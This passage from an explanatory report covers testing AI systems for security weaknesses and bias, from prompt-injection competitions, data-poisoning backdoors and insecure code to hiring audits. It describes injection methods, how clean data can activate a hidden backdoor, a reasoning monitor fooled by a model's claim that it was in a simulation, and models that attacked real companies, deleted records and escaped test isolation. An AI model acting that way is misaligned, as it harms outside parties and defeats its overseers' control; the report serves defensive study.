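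Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The rate is low partly because curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. Before that batch, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's reports.

Stenberg views the newer tools favourably overall. In May he wrote that AI analysers were "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than the other AI tools curl had used, and called the excitement about it mostly marketing. By autumn, he reported that invented flaws had practically disappeared from the reports curl received since the spring, and that AI-written reports often included a working demonstration of the flaw. Engineers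 at Aisle, a company that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities, had found 35 vulnerabilities that curl went on to publish, more than any other group or person.

In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The curl team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Seven weeks later, the same scanner produced the 45 reports that contained nothing above low severity. A project that ignored the scanner because most of its reports were minor could have missed the serious flaw.

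### More findings than people can check

Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' work. Maintainers can close a false report after assessing it, but for a real one they also have to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, and publish an advisory. In late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them and worried about his own hours and his colleagues' health. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

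Anthropic has a similar backlog. Between May 22 and November 2, its models produced 14,947 more candidate vulnerabilities while outside firms reviewed 4,476, so the number without outside review grew from 21,119 to 31,590. Anthropic describes human review as the "rate limiting step".

Hiring more reviewers would help with only part of the problem. The firms had confirmed 4,147 findings that had not gone to maintainers by that route. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers are short of time too, and Anthropic says some asked it to slow down. In July, Echo surveyed more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States. Help Net Security reports that 37% said their biggest barrier to improving software supply chain security was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned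 to spend more on detection next.

Curl's maintainers have tried to share the work. Since October 26, they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on a public page, where anyone can question the assessment or offer a fix. They considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but another organisation could then assign the CVE numbers. The public page gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, and Stenberg accepts this risk only for flaws below high severity. The arrangement depends on reporters not mistaking a serious flaw for a minor one. Stenberg says they almost never make that mistake because they tend to overstate what they find.

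## How are AI systems tested for security weaknesses of their own?

AI systems can find flaws in other people's software, but they also add weaknesses to the processes that use them. An attacker may be able to influence a system's inputs or training data, and then misuse any permissions the system has. A model that writes software may also write insecure code.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, lists the ten most critical risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranks first for the third edition in a row. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full list, which also includes data and model poisoning.

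Practitioners' concerns strongly influence this ranking. Prompt injection would not make the top ten based on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says there are few incidents because security teams work hard to prevent them. Unnoticed attacks would also be missing from the count.

### Instructions hidden in the material

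In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, a supplier's document or a log entry, to change what the system does. This can work because the model receives its developer's instructions and the outside material together. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the text strictly as data, but David C writes that language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" of this kind. The NCSC therefore warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports, and advises organisations to limit the damage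 it can do.

Testers look for this weakness by attacking the system themselves, which is called adversarial testing or red teaming. They give the system an ordinary task, plant an instruction in the material and record whether the forbidden outcome occurs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which that outcome occurs.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark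 an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from a summary of urgent messages.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an attacker may need only one success, and participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

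These rates do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. However, unskilled attempts lower the rates. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

### Attacks that change one detail

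Models released since then resist many standard attacks. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested whether these models also resist attacks whose goal is close to the user's request. For example, a user asks a banking assistant to set up a recurring payment of 50. A standard attack tries to make the assistant change the user's password instead. An attack closer to the request tries to make it schedule the payment for the wrong day, which Gong and colleagues class as an incorrect outcome, or change the amount to 51, which they class as harmful.

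They used a language model to generate the related attacks from a correct answer to each task, and checked that the intended outcomes were incorrect or harmful. They tested every model on the same attacks, with three attempts per case. An attempt did not count if the model made the same mistake without an attack. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks.

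| Model | Standard attacks | Related, incorrect outcome | Related, harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

Part of the gap may come from how Gong and colleagues counted successes. They generally counted a related attack as successful if the agent issued the specified command, but a standard attack had to produce the intended result in the simulated environment. The gap was still large on ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, where a language model judged both kinds of attack by whether the output followed the planted instruction. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, standard attacks succeeded 0.4%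 of the time and related ones with an incorrect outcome 33.0%. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the rates were 3.2% and 36.7%.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found a similar pattern in industrial paperwork, including safety data sheets, inspection reports and customs forms. Their attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, but three of the five models were small and old, so that average is a poor guide to current systems. Against the most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, attacks that told it to replace a true value with a false one succeeded 45% of the time, and no other type exceeded 5%. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction resembles an ordinary correction. They recommend comparing several sources, since a model cannot tell from one altered document which value is right.

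### What a passed test shows

Accuracy tests rely on future cases resembling the test cases, but attackers look for whatever makes the system fail. Answering 59 ordinary test cases correctly can show that a system will get fewer than 5% of similar cases wrong, but 59 failed attacks do not show that fewer than 5% of future attacks will succeed. Passing a security test shows only that the attacks tried did not work on that version of the system, in the number of attempts made.

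In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how much test results can depend on the attacks used. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, it reports that the strongest existing attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks in the test, and tried them on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is now old, but a test that uses only published attacks can still underestimate how vulnerable an agent is.

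Attacks are also more likely to succeed when repeated. CAISI tried five harmful goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt at every goal had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the goals would have been achieved within 25 attempts. Some goals must therefore have been much harder to achieve than others, a difference the average doesn't show. CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal separately, because sending a harmless email and running a malicious program have very different consequences.

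There is no settled method for testing AI agents against attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the "enormous space" of possible attacks written in ordinary language as an open problem. In January 2026, CAISI was still asking companies and researchers how they measure and improve agent security (CAISI, 2026).

### Limits on what the system may do

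Since no test can try every attack, OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. The system around the model should restrict what the model can do and what its output can reach. OWASP recommends giving an agent as few tools as possible, with only the functions and permissions that its job requires. For instance, an agent that summarises invoices does not need to be able to send payments.

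A tester can check such a limit by sending the forbidden request from the agent's account and confirming that the payment system refuses it. This doesn't require deceiving the model, and the refusal is stronger evidence than a failed prompt injection because it doesn't depend on what the model has read. But the test covers only the actions and routes tried, and someone may later widen the permissions.

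Limits help less when the harmful action uses a permission the job requires. An assistant that schedules payments can schedule the wrong amount. An agent that triages alerts can close a real one, and Canale warned that attackers may be able to write misleading text into the logs it reads. For these actions, the organisation still has to check the decision itself.

In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to work out in advance what could go wrong and to monitor the system in use. For repetitive work, it also advises them to consider alternatives that may carry less risk than an agent, including dropping tasks of little value. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's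 ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, organisations should start with lower-risk tasks and expand gradually.

### Poisoned data that looks harmless alone

An attacker can also act earlier, by adding examples to a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a name. Developers can screen training data for suspicious examples, or train a model on one batch and test how it behaves. Both checks are reliable only if a batch that is harmless on its own stays harmless when combined with the rest of the training data.

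Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show that this assumption can fail. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words, so a reader would have noticed nothing odd. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German.

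They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction and for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long still had no effect, so the extra training time was not the cause.

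Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the name always appears together with the number task, so training tends to link German to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the hidden influence. That leaves the name as the distinguishing feature, and training links German to the name instead. They express this with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

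strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ p + c ÷ (a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the strength is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, whereas unrelated examples leave it at 3%. The formula matches the general pattern but does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean data, as it did with another model.

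The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which a model games its grading criteria, under a prompt that asks it only to pass the grading. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, close to the 4.3% measured before this training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the figure rose to 15.7% under the same prompt but was only 4.5% under an ordinary one.

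Screening data piece by piece therefore cannot establish that the whole set is safe. A supplier's batch could pass inspection and a trial training run, then produce a backdoor once a developer combines it with clean data of the same kind. Testing the model trained on the full mixture gives better evidence, but could still miss the backdoor unless the test questions happen to include the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing sources, but they have not tested this. Nearly all their language-model experiments adjusted only a small set of added parameters in two small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs when developers train a large model from scratch.

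Even a small share of poisoned training data can also be enough to compromise a model. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on.

### Insecure code written by a model

Code from a model needs at least two kinds of test, because code that passes a functional test can still fail a security scan. A functional test runs the program and checks that it does what the user asked. A security scan searches the code for known dangerous patterns, such as a password stored in plain text.

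In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a model had to write the next line of a program, and an instruction planted in the file told it to turn off the check that confirms a server's identity. A program with that change still connects and returns the right data, so it would pass an ordinary functional test. A scanner would flag the line if it had a rule for that setting. But a clean scan shows only that the code matches none of the scanner's rules, so the code could still have flaws such as a missing permission check.

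In these coding tasks, standard attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but related attacks produced the specified harmful code in 49.5% of cases. Across the seven models, this rate ranged from 9.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 74.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the Gray Swan competition, 2.51% of attempts against coding agents succeeded. That figure is not comparable with the others because Gong and colleagues gave each case three attempts and asked for a single line of code, while the competition counted every attempt separately and usually required the agent to hide what it had done.

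Both studies measured attacks, so neither shows how often models write insecure code by mistake. Models do make such mistakes; for example, Anthropic's scanner proposed a faulty patch for curl.

### Testing again after a change

A new model, a new tool or a changed setting can make a system more or less resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on other models. Attacks that had beaten the most vulnerable models rarely worked on the most resistant ones, but the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that beat resistant models are therefore especially useful for retesting.

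The model's settings also affected how often attacks succeeded. Against Kimi K2, they succeeded 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not. An organisation that turns off reasoning to save money may therefore need to repeat its security tests, even though the model has the same name.

Old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. In the collection, 16% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement may be real, but participants had developed their attacks against the older model, not the newer one. A retest therefore needs new attacks as well as old ones. Gray Swan has run its competition repeatedly for this reason, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that took part in a related challenge.

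### When the test reaches real systems

Adversarial tests can themselves cause harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which a model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests.

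Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also entered outside systems. The research model stopped once it identified the systems as real.

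Anthropic first said the break-ins happened because the models thought the internet was part of the simulation. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards this belief and that they had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

The incidents also exposed gaps in earlier testing. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and that couldn't be solved within the permitted targets. In an exercise it has since built to do this, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the new exercise really is a simulation, so a model that identifies it as one is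 correct.

One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the worst case, the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Testers have to confirm the isolation themselves before the exercise starts, because telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect it. Models may still escape from an environment that is properly isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic now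 monitors its tests more closely and sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

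## How are AI decisions tested for bias?

An AI system can disadvantage a group of people without anyone attacking it. Testers look for this by comparing how often the system selects members of different groups, or by changing a detail that suggests someone's group, such as a name, and checking whether the decision changes. Most of the tests described here concern hiring, for which US regulators have had a numerical benchmark since 1978.

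### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 can be a sign of adverse impact, which means that a selection method puts a group at a substantial disadvantage.

When few people apply, a low ratio may be an accident. Bommasani and colleagues, who studied the screening company pymetrics, therefore counted adverse impact only where the gap was also statistically significant. Their test calculates a z-score, which compares the gap with the variation to expect from chance:

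z = (a − b) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1 ÷ n + 1 ÷ m))

Here a and b are the higher and lower selection rates, n and m are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. The usual cut-off is 1.96. If the groups had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap large enough to reach it only about 5% of the time.

Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another. The impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. The employer selected 105 of the 200 applicants, so p is 0.525 and the denominator is about 0.071. The z-score is 0.15 ÷ 0.071, or about 2.1. The ratio is below 0.8 and the z-score is above 1.96, so the difference counts as adverse impact.

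With 20 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the employer would select 12 from one group and 9 from the other. The ratio would still be 0.75, but the z-score would be only 0.95, so the gap could easily be due to chance. By contrast, an employer that selects 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,000 of 10,000 from another passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.83, even though its z-score of about 14 means the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

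A failed test can start an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The investigation may also consider whether the employer needs the selection method and whether a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose.

### Changing only the name

Selection rates can differ because one group's applicants were better qualified for the job. A paired test rules out that explanation by submitting the same application twice and changing only a name or another sign of group membership. A consistent difference in the results must come from that change. With language models, the tester has to repeat each version to distinguish bias from random variation.

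Webster's 2025 test of chatbots worked this way. Including a nameless copy revealed that GPT-4o marked the weakest résumé down for having any name, which comparing one name with another would not have shown.

Researchers can test employers in a similar way. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The experiment found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions.

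Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies the idea to decisions that a system has already made. The auditor takes an applicant's record and replaces the details that reveal group membership, or closely track it, with those of the most favoured group. The qualifications stay the same. The system then scores the altered record, and the auditor calculates

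shift = original score − new score

Barach counts a decision as biased if it changes when the record is altered. Suppose the pass mark is 50. An applicant whose score rises from 48 to 52 with the altered record has a shift of −4 (the original score minus the altered one), and the decision changes from reject to advance. Another applicant's score rises from 20 to 30. That shift is larger, at −10, but the system rejects both versions, so the decision doesn't count as biased.

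The method produces a list of cases for a reviewer to reopen, which an impact ratio can't do. In Barach's test, checking 5% of decisions found 55% of the people who were denied a favourable result because of their group details. Choosing cases by group membership found 6%. However, the test used US census records, not a real hiring system, and treated an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Barach also used the re-scoring to define which people the system had harmed, so the 55% measures how well the method ranks cases by its own definition. Other judges of fairness might pick different cases.

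A paired test can also miss bias in the details that the tester does not change. Barach treated education and weekly working hours as qualifications, although both can be related to a person's sex, race or age. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially, but it stayed below the legal benchmark.

### Equal precision or equal error rates

Neither kind of test checks whether the system selected suitable people. An employer that knew who was suitable could also compare the system's errors across groups. It might want equal precision, so that a recommendation is equally likely to be right in every group. It might also want equal error rates, so that suitable applicants have the same chance of rejection in every group and unsuitable applicants have the same chance of selection.

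In general, a system cannot achieve both when the share of suitable applicants, the base rate, differs between groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in 2017 with an identity that connects the four quantities:

false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false-negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate, the second and third terms are the same for both. The first term depends only on the base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different false-positive rates.

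Take two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The system has a precision of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (0.80) | 160 of 200 (0.80) |
| False-negative rate | 100 of 500 (0.20) | 40 of 200 (0.20) |
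| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (0.20) | 40 of 800 (0.05) |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. The employer could raise group B's false-positive rate to 0.20 by selecting 160 of its unsuitable applicants, but then only half of those selected from group B would be suitable.

The first version also fails the four-fifths test, because it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.40. With equal error rates, the ratio is 0.64, which still fails. The same set of decisions can therefore meet one reasonable definition of fairness and fail two others.

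The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the system never selects an unsuitable person. Neither is likely in practice. Chouldechova studied scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the data Barach used from one such system, COMPAS, 52.3% of African-American defendants and 39.1% of white defendants reoffended. With the precision and false-negative rate in the table, the identity gives false-positive rates of about 22% and 13%, respectively. A false positive here is someone wrongly predicted to reoffend, so the group with the higher base rate bears more of the harm.

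Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, which is one reason why hiring audits compare selection rates instead.

### One vendor's models, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues used selection rates to test pymetrics' models on real applicants. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but had no power to edit or veto the research.

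Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the positions and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues found the same with pooled data, then tested each position separately because discrimination is assessed job by job under US guidelines.

| Group | Recommended overall | Ratio to white applicants | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
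| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

All the overall ratios are well above 0.8, but 25.87% of the applications from Black applicants, or 39,986, went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one such position. Positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants received 14.74% of the applications from Asian applicants, or 115,317. If the models at these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the group with the highest rate, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

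A total can hide such gaps if they run in opposite directions. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, illustrated this with warehouse and finance jobs, as Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports. With invented numbers, her example looks like this:

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
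| Finance | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Both together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.00 |

The results for each job fail the four-fifths test, with a z-score of 4.4, but the totals for the two groups are equal. A group B applicant who wants warehouse work gains nothing from the other model's bias in favor of group B in finance.

Bana told Dunham that this was roughly the pattern in the data. The published figures suggest a less symmetrical pattern, because adverse impact on white applicants was rare. Small gaps at many positions probably masked the wide gaps at others more often than opposite gaps cancelled them out. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the problem. The group ratio fell below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering, where each group had ten or fewer testable positions.

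When so many positions are tested, some will fail by chance. Of the 772 positions where Bommasani and colleagues could test outcomes for Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap. They then applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, which left 82 positions, or the 10.6% shown in the table. They note that the uncorrected count may matter just as much in enforcement, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

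About 60% of the race data is missing because some employers did not let pymetrics ask for it and applicants could decline to answer. More than half of the positions had too few answers to test outcomes for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to understate the problem, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race or find adverse impact at positions they could not test. The measured ratios could also be too high or too low if people who answered the question did better or worse in the games than those who did not.

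The models scored games, so the results may not apply to software that reads résumés. But they do show a limit of paired tests, because changing an applicant's name would have made no difference to the score from a model that receives only game results. Pymetrics had also tried to remove group differences from each model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for the seven models they inspected. Passing such a check during development did not guarantee equal results among the people who later applied.

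Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether any of these gaps were illegal, partly because they did not know whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. Recruiters who use the recommendations may also add to a bias or correct it.

### The same applicant rejected everywhere

Using one vendor for many employers can also harm individuals, whatever group they belong to. Pymetrics reused applicants' game results, so several models could score an applicant on the same results. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, so anyone who applied to more than one of them got the same score each time.

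Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received "do not recommend" for all four. If every model rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, and their decisions were unrelated, about 3% would be rejected for all four. When Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate instead of the average, the share of applicants rejected for every position was still higher than chance would produce, at every number of applications they examined.

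They repeated the analysis on the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, in which employers did not all use the same vendor. The share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what would be expected if the employers' decisions were unrelated. The comparison is imperfect because those applications were for entry-level jobs in the United States, whereas pymetrics' applicants came from many countries and sought jobs up to director level.

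Because the models always give the same score to the same game results, the researchers could also test how people would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. Pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people do not apply for hundreds of unrelated jobs, so the researchers also ran a simulation limited to positions connected to each person's own by shared applicants. In that simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

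An impact ratio cannot detect when every employer rejects the same people, even for a single position. Those people may have no legally protected characteristic in common, and each employer sees only its own decisions.

### An audit of a whole hiring process

The pymetrics study examined one step, the model's recommendation. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through a longer process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst turns its requirements into search terms. TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, then returns matching candidates. The analyst shortlists some of them, and the employer makes the final decision. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

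Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which works out at an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
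| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

For salaries below €15,000, the ratio was 1.010. Women's disadvantage was therefore concentrated in the better-paid and full-time jobs. It was also larger than average among people aged 46 to 55, of whom the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women.

Women were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average than men's. Differences in sector explain only part of this gap, because women's vacancies paid less within 15 of the 20 sectors. In internet and technology, the gap was €2,012.

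The ratio of 0.786 is only just below the 0.8 benchmark. The very small p-value shows that the gap between men and women is unlikely to be chance, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. Galdón-Clavell advises caution with figures this close to the benchmark and notes that Spanish and EU law set no such threshold.

The contrast between overall parity and unequal shortlists also depends on the stage of the process, because the overall figure describes hiring and the table describes shortlisting. In 2017, the shortlisting rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points, so an auditor looking at that stage would have found a gap without breaking the data down by salary. By 2022, the gap had shrunk to less than 1.3 points. But shortlisting rates had also fallen from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy, so the narrower gap may not mean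 that the process had become fairer.

Galdón-Clavell could not establish what caused the differences. The software, the analysts and the mix of candidates could all have contributed. TalentClue did not give Barcelona Activa or the auditor access to its matching logic, the weight it gives each factor or the results of any fairness tests it had run. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or search terms they used, or which candidates the platform left out. The data did not cover skills or experience, so the auditor could not compare equally qualified men and women. The candidate's gender was also missing from 24% of records.

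Some gaps in the data are themselves findings. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. An impact ratio would not reveal any of these problems, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

Very small groups are also hard to assess. The agency shortlisted about ten of 285 entries from non-binary candidates (3.51%), compared with 11.89% of entries from men. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the true ratio between the two rates is uncertain.

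Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should monitor selection rates continuously, not only through occasional audits. Eticas, the organisation behind the audit, has an interest in this advice because auditing is its business. Still, the change between 2017 and 2022 shows how quickly an audit can become outdated, even when nobody has knowingly retrained the system.

### What New York City requires

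New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test automated hiring tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not require figures for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

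The audit covers only the tool, not the process around it. In Barcelona, it would not have had to consider how analysts chose search terms or whom they left off a shortlist. Checking the tool alone makes it easier to tell whether the software is at fault, but an employer can pass the audit even if the process as a whole disadvantages a group.

The city also lets a vendor supply an auditor with past data from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the official guidance does not distinguish between overall ratios and ratios for each position, and its worked example appears to merge all the data. A pymetrics audit that merged the data would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed every position with adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators calculate the ratio separately for each position.

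Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 review by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 5%. Of the published audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. Published results may be better than unpublished ones, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tool, and an employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that it does not. The high pass rate is therefore not evidence that most tools treat groups equally.

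A second review, by Gerchick and colleagues in 2025, examined 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias". The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement weak.

### The case against Workday

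Mobley v. Workday may test whether a software vendor can be liable for bias in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued in February 2023. Some of his rejections came within hours of applying, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The plaintiffs say this raises the question of whether a person had reviewed his application.

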